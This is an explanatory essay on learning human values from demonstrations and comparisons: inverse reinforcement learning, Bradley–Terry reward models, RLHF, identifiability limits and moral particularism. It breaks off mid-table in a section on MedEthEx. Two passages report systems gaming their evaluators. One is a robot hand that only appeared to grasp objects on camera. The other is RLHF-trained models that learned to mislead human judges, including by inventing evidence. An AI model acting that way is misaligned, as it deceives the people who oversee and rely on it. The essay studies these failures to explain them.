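# Learning human values from choices and demonstrations, and making the learned norms readable to the people who check them

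## How a machine learns what people consider right, and who has to read the result

Value learning is the branch of AI research that studies how systems can infer from examples what people want or consider right. The usual alternative is for a programmer to write the goal down, but for many goals nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to express the goal as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person. Most people can still tell a well-scrambled egg from a bad one, and value learning uses that ability.

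The examples are mainly demonstrations and pairwise comparisons. A demonstration is a recording of someone's actions as they behave the way the system should, such as an hour of careful driving. In a pairwise comparison, a person picks the better of two options, such as two video clips of a robot or two patients who need the same kidney. The person's recorded answer is a label. Evaluators are the people who supply labels or check what a system learned from them. A system usually fits a reward function to either kind of data. This function gives each situation or action a number, with higher numbers meaning better. The learned norm is the standard of conduct inside that function, whether or not anyone could put it into words.

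### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reasons behind a demonstration rather than copying it, which would be simpler. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a high total reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the reverse problem of finding the reward function from the behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is the best available.

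Suppose a driver slows down outside a school and arrives half a minute late. If the driver is acting well by their own standards, something in those standards matters more than the lost thirty seconds. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) made this kind of inference manageable by treating the expert as someone who maximises a weighted sum of known features, which for driving might be speed, distance to the next car and time lost. A program can then guess the weights, work out the best behaviour under that guess, compare it with the demonstrations feature by feature, and correct the weights where the two differ. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) defines success as inferring a reward under which the best behaviour is the same as the expert's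 or close enough to it. The method relies heavily on the assumption that the expert acts optimally, and even then many reward functions fit the same behaviour, as the next section discusses.

Learning from demonstrations also requires somebody who can perform the task. Christiano and colleagues pointed to robots with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one, which people cannot easily steer through a task. A person who cannot demonstrate a task can still compare two attempts at it, as long as they can recognise the better one.

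### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry rule

A choice between two options shows which one the person put ahead, but not by how much. The Bradley–Terry rule, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, fills the gap with an assumption. Every option has a score s, and the chance that a person chooses A over B is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

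Equal scores give a chance of one half, and the chance approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference in two players' Elo points estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of kidney patients who differed in features such as the number of dependents and the years of life each would gain from a transplant. Suppose a patient's score is 0.6 for each dependent plus 0.2 for each year gained. Patient A has 2 dependents and would gain 10 years, for a score of 1.2 + 2.0 = 3.2. Patient B has no dependents and would gain 14 years, for a score of 2.8. A logistic function converts the difference of 0.4 into a chance of about 0.60 that a person chooses A.

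Anyone can read this rule, in which one dependent counts for as much as three years of life. The score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, as Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

In practice, the weights have to be worked out from the choices people made. A computer starts with arbitrary weights, computes the probability they give to each choice, and adjusts them to make the whole set of choices as probable as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. For example, if the current weights are 0.6 for dependents and 0.2 for years, they give patient A a 0.60 probability of being chosen over patient B. If the person does choose A, the prediction was 0.40 short of certainty. Multiplying this shortfall by the differences between the patients (2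 more dependents for A, 4 fewer years) gives the direction of the correction, which is more weight on dependents and less on years. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become about 0.608 and 0.184, and the predicted probability of choosing A rises to 0.62. If the person had chosen B, the weights would have moved the other way and by a larger amount, because B had a predicted probability of only 0.40. Over many choices, the corrections come to cancel out and the weights settle.

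The procedure is old and amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, observes. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites many proofs that maximum likelihood finds the true parameters when the data follow the Bradley–Terry rule. People's choices may not follow it. Under the rule, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in reward between two options widens. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this of their evaluators, so they assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

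### Reward models

With two features, the weighted sum needs only two weights. Nobody has a list of features for a video clip or a page of text, so researchers replace the weighted sum with a neural network that takes in the whole clip or page and returns a single number. They fit the network in the same way as before. Any reward function fitted to human labels in this way, including such a network, is called a reward model.

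Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. In the first, a program controlling a simulated robot or playing an Atari game adjusted its behaviour to raise the reward predicted by a model. In the second, a person watched pairs of clips of that behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, declared a tie or answered "can't tell". The third kept refitting the reward model to all the answers so far. The team used comparisons because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. With about 900 answers, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post announcing the work, adds that a reward function that took two hours to write by hand had produced a less elegant flip.

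Chatbot developers adopted the same method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect comparisons of its replies and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. The reward model is usually also a language model, with a last layer that outputs one number. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. Another stage rewards correct answers that a program can check.

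The last step magnifies the reward model's preferences, including mistaken ones. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for its ideal result. The trained model's probability for each reply is the original probability multiplied by exp(β × reward), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. β sets how strongly training favours high-reward replies. If two replies were equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 0.4, as with the two patients, evaluators would favour the higher-reward reply about 60% of the time. With β at 5, the trained model produces that reply 7.4 times as often as the other, or in about 88% of the cases where it gives one of the two.

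### The robot hand

OpenAI's post also reports a failure in a task where a robot had to grasp an object and evaluators judged its attempts on video. The robot learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it, and people approved. Their labels were reasonable descriptions of what was on the screen, but the reward model had learned something like "the hand covers the object in the picture". On the clips that evaluators saw, that norm fitted their labels as well as "the hand holds the object", so more labels of the same sort would have confirmed it. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let people judge depth.

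Looking more carefully at the behaviour was enough to find this error, but errors in text can be harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long passages. After RLHF with a reward model fitted to human judgements on that task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, while the model's accuracy barely changed. Among other things, the model had learned to invent supporting evidence. The models were small and are now long outdated, and the time limit made the evaluators' job harder than necessary. But as with the robot hand, training rewarded whatever evaluators approved, and it was easier to get their approval than to be correct.

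This is why people want to read the learned norm itself, as well as watch the behavior it produces. A learned norm is legible if an evaluator can read it well enough to predict its verdicts and spot its errors. An evaluator who read "reward is high when the hand covers the object in the image" would have objected at once. The objection has to come from evaluators, or from people who know what the evaluators meant, because the wrong norm fits the data well.

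### Four places where error can enter

Between what a person values and the description of a learned norm that somebody finally reads, there are four steps at which something can go wrong:

- from what the person values to the label;
- from labels to the data collected;
- from the data to the learned rule;
- from the learned rule to the description people read.

A label can fail to express a value because the evaluator could not see what mattered, as with the robot hand, or because the evaluator had no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion. In existing collections of ratings, they found that leaving out the least consistent evaluators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining evaluators are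 not necessarily right, but the result means that many "majority" labels depend on people who contradict themselves. Even consistent evaluators may judge by different standards. One may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive", and both will pass any test of stability. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices are probably sound when one reply is clearly better.

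Even honest, stable labels can leave gaps in the data, because people can only choose among the options they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some users would like a reply that speaks to their faith, others a secular one. If the model that drafts the options produces only secular replies, comparing them can't reveal this difference. The team surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide variation in which replies they liked, then sampled sets of four replies from 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained even one reply that leaned towards traditional values. Asking a model for four replies that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%, so the gap came from how the replies were sampled rather than from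 what the models were able to write. Collecting labels only at the start of training can also leave gaps. When Christiano and colleagues did this, one program learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly.

The learned rule also reflects influences that no evaluator supplied. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group as Christian and colleagues, scored every entry in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, the one built on Google's Gemma model ranked forms of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama ranked "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues then trained pairs of their own with identical data and settings. With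 about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that did not close the gap for a third base model, Qwen.

A simple rule can go wrong at this step for the opposite reason, because it isn't flexible enough. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed considered whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. This is a heuristic, a shortcut that ignores part of the information. A weighted sum cannot represent it, because it must give four dependents twice the credit of two. A neural network could learn the shortcut, but *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) notes that people would not be able to see that it had.

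### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Evaluators can read either an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation. An interpretable model has a form that people can read directly, such as the two kidney weights or a small decision tree. A post-hoc explanation is a description, made after training, of a model that people cannot read. The last of the four errors, a mismatch between the rule and its description, can occur only with a post-hoc explanation, because an interpretable model is both the rule and the description. A reader can still misunderstand an interpretable model.

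Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on explanations. An explanation that matched the original model in every case could replace it, so any explanation still needed alongside the model must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which. An explanation can also reach the same verdicts as the model for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that does not. Rudin adds that a three-rule model using only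 age and past crimes predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS.

That last point holds for the kind of data Rudin had in mind, tables whose columns already mean something, such as the data on kidney patients. Chatbot replies don't come in that form, so evaluators of reward models for text will mostly have to settle for post-hoc explanations. Not all of these are approximations in Rudin's sense. The one-word search gives exact scores, because the reward model itself computes them, and it revealed a difference in values that nobody could have found by reading the preference data. However, it covers only one-word replies, which people rarely ask a chatbot for.

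## What choices and demonstrations can and cannot determine

More data often corrects a system that has learned the wrong rule, but some errors remain however much data it gets. Even a complete, error-free record of what a person does fits many different reward functions, some of which would lead a machine to do the opposite of what the person wants.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

Suppose a driver slows down outside a school, and three observers propose different reward functions to explain it. The first subtracts 1 for lost time and adds 10 for keeping the children safe, so slowing down is worth 9 and driving on is worth 0. The second also subtracts 1 for lost time but adds 10 for avoiding a fine from the speed camera at the gate, so the totals are the same. The third gives 0 to everything, including lost time, so all actions tie and slowing down is still a best action.

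All three reward functions meet the condition in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that no other behaviour earns more than the observed behaviour. Ng and Russell called the problem of several functions meeting this condition degeneracy. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the constant function, whose margin is 0, but doesn't distinguish between safety and the fine, which both have a margin of 9.

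Allowing for mistakes also rules out the constant reward function. Many later methods assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the chance of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry rule with β multiplying the difference in scores. A constant reward then predicts that the driver slows down half the time, so seeing the driver slow down on 95 days out of 100 is strong evidence against it. Kim, Garg and colleagues make this point about a closely related family of models in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and complain that the constant-reward example has given people the wrong impression that rewards are never identifiable.

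To find out whether a driver slows down near a school for safety or to avoid a fine, someone has to remove the speed camera and watch again. The difference matters as soon as a machine uses the learned reward somewhere else, because a self-driving car that had learned to avoid fines would speed past every school without a camera. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, work on carrying behaviour over to new environments. Their method computes a centroid, a kind of average, of all the rewards that explain the observed behaviour, which they call the feasible set. The average is a sensible hedge, but the driver's behaviour doesn't show that it is the right reward. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) still describe the problem as ill-posed.

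### The planner and the reward

So far the driver has acted well by their own standards, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the person is. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which is everything that turns those wants into actions, including skill, bias and forgetfulness. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy, which is what they would do in every situation. The observer sees only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the whole policy and the whole environment, so that their result doesn't depend on how much behavior was observed.

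With only two actions available to the driver, at least three combinations fit:

| Planner | Reward for slowing down | Reward for driving on | Resulting action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Slows down |
| Takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Slows down |
| Slows down whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Slows down |

In the first row the driver wants to slow down, in the second the driver wants to drive on but always chooses wrongly, and in the third the driver wants nothing in particular. The planner in the last row would also fit any other pair of numbers. This proves Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Removing the camera no longer helps, because a driver who always does the worst thing according to a negated reward will act exactly like the sensible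 driver on every street.

Regret is the difference between the reward a policy receives and the most that any policy could have received. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an assisting machine does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half of the worst possible regret.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The explanations in the second and third rows of the table are implausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot rule them out by preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

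1. Any pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour also contains it, since running the planner on the reward gives the policy. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone.
2. A few extra lines turn the policy into a degenerate pair. One is "follow this policy and ignore the reward". Another is a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. A third negates both parts of the second.
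3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as short as any pair can be. If the policy takes 10,000 bits to write down, they might take 10,050.
4. Negating the planner and the reward of any pair takes only a few more symbols, so a sensible account of a person and its mirror image have about the same length.
5. The sensible account is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to describe the person's mistakes as mistakes.

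Suppose the driver slows down on every school day except the first day of term, when they forget that the holidays are over. In a sensible account, the driver wants to slow down every time, and a description of when and how they forget explains the exception. In the degenerate account, the driver wanted to go fast that morning. This account needs no theory of forgetting because it assumes the driver never makes mistakes.

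Armstrong and Mindermann derive the first four steps but offer the fifth as a conjecture. Their evidence is the amount of detail in human error. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these people would have to include the size of each effect. They add that thinkers have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

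The argument depends on this conjecture more than the phrase "about the same length" suggests. The standard way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. If negating everything adds ten bits, a preference for simplicity may well be enough to reject the mirror image. But the same arithmetic would count heavily against the sensible account if it is even slightly longer than the account without mistakes, which is very likely because people are so complicated.

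The formal results assume an agent with a finite set of actions and a fixed response to each situation. They also assume a "reasonable" programming language, one that can express operations such as "take the largest" or "negate" briefly. Only someone who already knew the true planner-reward pair could invent a language that gives it a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann also checked whether other measures of simplicity would help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate pairs near the minimum. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone, or of the planner alone, does not help either, because each degenerate pair has one part that is almost trivial.

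### Normative assumptions

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, an observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as reasonable behaviour, that nobody could deduce from observation alone. Examples include "people mostly do what serves their goals" and "forgetting the date is a mistake". Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be without an added premise.

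The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can work out each other's wishes, and often agree about them, only because they share normative assumptions. But people don't share all of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same conduct, and another in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer. So a system that takes its assumptions from its evaluators will have to take them from particular people, who may not agree on what was a mistake.

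One way to supply the assumptions is to learn people's biases on tasks where their goal is already known. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A system that wrongly assumed the student overvalues short-term pleasure might conclude that they enjoy long nights of writing. It might then delete the draft so that they could enjoy writing it again.

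The experiments used simulated demonstrators moving around a grid of good and bad squares. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some gave in to small rewards along their route. In one version, a neural network learned to imitate a demonstrator's planning on tasks with known rewards, and the program then inferred the rewards on new tasks from the demonstrator's behaviour. In the other version, no rewards were known, so the program kept the learned planner close to optimal instead. Without known rewards or this constraint, observing many tasks would not have been enough, because the behaviour on every task would also fit a demonstrator who minimises the negated reward.

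Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could beat assuming the wrong bias, but they lost more accuracy by replacing an exact planning calculation with a neural network than they gained from learning the bias. That loss came from using 2019 networks and may be much smaller today. Even with better networks, somebody would still have to state what the person wants on the practice tasks. The method also assumes that people plan in the same way on similar tasks, which the team calls a strong assumption because people may well have different biases for different tasks.

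Another reply is to combine several kinds of feedback. The driver who forgot the first day of term would probably remember it when comparing two video clips of cars passing a school, and if asked, they would say that they had meant to slow down. In practice this could help a lot, because different kinds of feedback go wrong in different ways. But comparing clips and answering questions are also things people do, so they are part of the policy, and mirror images fit them as well. For example, suppose we negate the two kidney patients' scores, from 3.2 and 2.8 to −3.2 and −2.8, and assume that people lean towards the lower score. The predicted chance of choosing the first patient is still 0.60. The choices therefore cannot determine whether a higher score means that people value an option more or less. The Bradley–Terry rule settles this by assuming that people more often choose what they value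 more.

This assumption is hard to dispute for the kidney patients, but it is less safe where evaluators can't see what matters, as with the robot hand.

In practice, most researchers restrict the class of planners by assuming that people always or usually choose the best action, which rules out every mirror image. This is a normative assumption too, and a plausible one. But no class that a researcher can write down will fit real people exactly, so it matters how much harm a small misfit does.

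### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mismatches with real human behaviour the usual models tolerate. A model that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates none, but the Boltzmann-rational model is much more tolerant. As long as people take the best action more often than any other, the learned reward has the same best behaviour as the true one, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. Getting β wrong does no harm, so nobody needs to know exactly how error-prone the evaluators are.

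None of the standard models is robust to a mistake about what people expect their actions to lead to, or about the discount rate, which is how much less people care about a reward when it comes later. In 2022, Skalse and Abate wrote that a nearly correct discount rate would "presumably" give a nearly correct reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that this is not guaranteed.

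An example with a single choice shows why. A walker can go straight home, which is worth 0, or take a detour with a first stage the walker likes (+100) and a second the walker dislikes (−104). With a discount rate of 0.95, a reward one step later counts for 95% of its size, so the detour is worth 100 − 0.95 × 104 = 1.2 and the walker takes it. Now suppose a system tries to infer the walker's reward from this choice but assumes a discount rate of 0.97. The exact opposite reward, −100 for the first stage and +104 for the second, would also explain the detour, because −100 + 0.97 × 104 = 0.88. Multiplying both numbers by about 1.36 makes the detour worth 1.2 again, so a Boltzmann-rational model predicts the same choice probabilities as before. Yet at the walker's actual discount rate of 0.95, this opposite reward would make going straight home the better choice.

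Skalse and Abate measure such errors on a scale from 0 to 1. Two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order, at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and near 0.5 if they are almost unrelated. They prove that if the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, no standard model can guarantee an error below 0.5. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

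The same holds when we are wrong about what people expect their actions to do. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery floor, where a step to the right lands straight to the right or on either of the two diagonals, each with probability one third. A reward of 1 for every outcome averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal. Someone who expects to slip will act the same under both rewards, but on a dry floor the second reward is −1 for every step to the right.

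These are worst cases. A walker whose likes and dislikes are that large and almost cancel out would be unusual, but one such case is enough to break a guarantee that has to hold for all rewards. If only one step in the environment can carry any reward, the problem with the discount rate disappears. Restricting a system to simple rewards may therefore make it less sensitive to errors about people, as long as the true reward is among the simple ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also reports experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the reward, but better models led to smaller ones. These results are more encouraging than the theorems, which show that even a nearly correct model can lead to a large error.

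Experience can also put a person outside the assumed class. Evaluators get better at a task while they are labelling, but most methods treat them as experts from the start. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated demonstrators who were still learning to cross an icy grid. There were 25 possible reward functions, so a blind guess had a 4% chance of being right. After 181 demonstrations, a program that assumed the demonstrator was already an expert gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%. A program that modelled the learning did far better, usually even when it had the details wrong. In one series of tests, it gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% under most of the incorrect settings tried.

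A beginner's choices can reveal preferences that an expert's choices hide. Giles and Chan describe a choice between two actions, each of which leads to an apple or a banana with equal probability. An expert has no reason to prefer either action, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. A beginner who repeats an action after getting an apple and switches after getting a banana shows that they prefer apples. The practical lesson for collecting labels is either to let evaluators practise first, as Christiano and colleagues did, or to record the order of the labels and model how the evaluators learn.

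### Reading a reward that fits the data

The rival reward functions in this section all fit the data equally well, so a reader cannot choose between them by checking the fit, which is usually the first thing a reader wants to know. The walker's reward and its opposite are both short lists of numbers that anyone can read. Even with a complete record of the walks, an analyst could not tell which is right, although the walker could say at once.

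A reader who knows what the person wanted can check more than how well the norm fits the data. They can check what it implies in situations the data left out, such as a school without a speed camera, and which labels it treats as mistakes. When people are known to make occasional mistakes, a perfect fit is a reason for suspicion. For example, a norm that fits every one of the driver's mornings also fits the first day of term, which the driver would not want a machine to learn from.

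A learned reward can also contain numbers that look alarming but don't affect behavior. Suppose it gives the driver 95 for turning into the school's street and takes away 100 for leaving it one step later. With a discount rate of 0.95, the two cancel exactly, and the driver behaves as if neither were there. An evaluator who saw only the first number would think the system had learned to favor school streets. Skalse and Abate advise examining learned rewards carefully before using them, and point to Jenner and Gleave's work on rewriting reward functions into forms that are easier to interpret.

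The words in a readable norm also need checking. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She calls his bet, either because she wants his money or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win. These opposite motives lead to the same action in this hand. Alice's program could estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half, or estimate it from Bob's confident manner and call if it is below one half. Reading the program would reveal her motive only if a variable called "cards" actually holds the cards. Similarly, a reward function for the driver could put a large weight on a feature called "safety" that records whether there is a camera at the gate.

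## Whether moral judgement can be written as rules: the philosophical dispute and the first programs

The driver's reward function contained only a few numbers, but moral judgement in general may not have such a short form. Philosophers have long argued about whether good judgement follows principles. If it doesn't, any norm short enough for evaluators to read will leave out some of what they know. Two early groups of programs that learned ethics from examples are relevant to this dispute. One was a neural network that sorted cases without producing a principle, and the other produced principles that anyone can read.

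### Features that change sides

Moral particularism is the view that right and wrong do not depend on principles. Its best-known defender, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, argues from holism about reasons, the view that a consideration can be a reason for an act in one case and not in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a remark whose humour may be a reason to make it on one occasion, a reason not to on another, and no reason either way on a third. If a joke is offensive, a holist can say that the offence cancels the value of the humour altogether, rather than outweighing it.

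Atomists think that if a feature counts for or against one action, it counts the same way wherever it occurs, while holists think this can change with context. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* illustrates the difference with a bluffing game. For an atomist, lying to the other players still counts against the bluff, but their enjoyment outweighs it. A holist can say that lying counts in favour of the bluff in this game, because it makes the game more exciting.

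The weighted sum for kidney patients is atomist, since having a dependent always counts in a patient's favour. The theory W. D. Ross published in 1930 is also atomist. It has seven "prima facie duties", such as keeping promises and not causing harm. Each duty always counts, but a stronger one can override it. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case.

Holism alone doesn't rule out principles. "Humour counts in favour of a remark unless the remark is offensive" is a principle, and it specifies when humour stops counting. Generalists, who think that morality is best understood through principles, add that Kant arguably treated happiness this way, as something that counts only when it is consistent with the moral law. Dancy answered that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents".

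To show that no finite set of principles is enough, particularists must also claim that the exceptions never run out. For example, killing is wrong, except in self-defence, unless the defender overreacts, and so on. *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* (Cullity, 2002) defends a weak version of particularism, in which some features count for an act in some cases and against it in others, while other features always count the same way.

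For a learning system, endless exceptions are a more serious problem than features that count for an action in some cases and against it in others. Even a small decision tree can represent such a feature, but nobody can finish writing a rule with endless exceptions.

### Whether there is a pattern to learn

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) describes someone whose verdict on an action changes as they learn more facts about it. The person judges the action wrong on learning that it broke a promise, then right on learning that breaking the promise saved a life, and then wrong again on learning that many more people died as a result.

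Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument against particularism starts from the widely accepted idea that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some natural fact. In principle, then, someone could write a rule listing every combination of natural facts that makes an action right. The list may be infinite, yet people learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and apply it competently to new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this is possible only if the items on the list have something in common that people can learn. A statement of what the items have in common would be a moral principle.

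Dancy replied in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), which appeared before the argument he was answering. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction of the reply, people may learn moral terms from prototypes, as they learn the word "bird". Typical birds fly and have feathers, but we also call penguins, which can't fly, and featherless chicks birds because they have enough of the typical features. We might recognise right actions in the same way, even if saving a drowning child and telling a justified lie have no natural feature in common.

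The example supports Dancy's point about learning more than his claim that there is no common factor. Birds do have a common factor, their shared ancestry, though children learn the word "bird" without knowing about it. "Has enough of the typical features" also becomes a rule once someone lists the features and says how many are enough. Particularists also compare moral judgement to perception or skill, because a good person often sees what to do without consulting a principle. Generalists reply that grammar has rules, yet fluent speakers hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, and most of them couldn't state the rules.

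Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. If a network judged new cases as well as thoughtful people do, and nobody could extract a principle from it, this would show that a system can learn a pattern without stating it. It would not show that the pattern is impossible to state, because a trained network is a finite list of numbers with fixed instructions for using them, which amounts to an exact rule for every case it can take in.

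A particularist can fairly object that such a list of numbers is not a moral principle. Both sides in the dispute agree that a principle has to explain its verdicts and leave out irrelevant detail, which the gigantic rule about natural facts doesn't do. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), the philosopher Marcello Guarini uses the idea of a "surveyable" standard, one of limited length and complexity. Evaluators need such a standard too, because if a network has none, they can only test it case by case, whether it is as small as Guarini's or as large as Delphi, a language model trained on people's moral judgements. If they look for a standard and don't find one, they still won't know whether one exists.

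### Guarini's network

In 2006, Guarini took up Dancy's suggestion by training a small network to classify cases of killing and allowing to die as acceptable or unacceptable. Guarini described the network and a larger set of cases in 2013. In every case, one of two people, Jack and Jill, kills the other or allows the other to die. Each case also has one of six motives and one of eight consequences.

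The network reads a case one phrase at a time, for example "Jill", "kills", "Jack", "in self-defence". After each phrase, it copies the values of its 24 internal units into a memory that it uses to read the next. A single output unit should end at 1 if the action is permissible and at −1 if it isn't. In the later version, Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing.

One training method corrected the network's verdict only at the end of each case. Another also corrected its verdicts along the way, each based on the part of the case it had read so far. The second method was always faster, and it trained some networks that the first could not.

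After training, Guarini plotted all 326 cases by the values of the network's internal units. The permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the direction in which the values varied most. The distances between cases also contained information that the verdicts did not. Guarini had labelled killing someone to escape an imposed burden as impermissible, and allowing someone to die for the same reason as permissible. The network learned both verdicts, but on one measure of distance, one such killing case lay closer to the permissible cases than to the other impermissible ones. People sometimes change their minds about a case because it resembles another, and Guarini suggests that distances like these could help explain how.

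Guarini concluded from the 2006 experiment that Dancy's particularism has some insights but may underestimate the importance of certain kinds of principle. In 2013 Guarini argued that contributory standards describe the network's behaviour well. Under a contributory standard, a feature such as killing always counts against an action, though how much it counts can depend on the rest of the case. This is less rigid than a fixed weight, but it is still the kind of principle Dancy rejects.

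The experiment can't settle the dispute, because a world of two people, two acts and fourteen motives and consequences has no room for endless exceptions. The successful training method may also have supplied part of the answer. Labelling "Jill kills Jack" before adding any motive or consequence is close to telling the network that killing is wrong unless something justifies it. The contributory standards are a post-hoc explanation too, so Rudin's warning about such explanations applies to them.

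### MedEthEx: a principle from four cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted a program that would output a principle. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes their first result, MedEthEx, which advises on a single medical dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment, and the doctor must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind.

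The program scores both actions on three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. The scores run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. One patient refuses, on long-held religious grounds, an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. Accepting his decision scores −2, −2 and +2 on the three duties, and trying again scores +2, +2 and −1. Subtracting the second set from the first gives −4, −4 and +3. The team trained the program on this case and three others:

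| Patient's refusal | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Right action |
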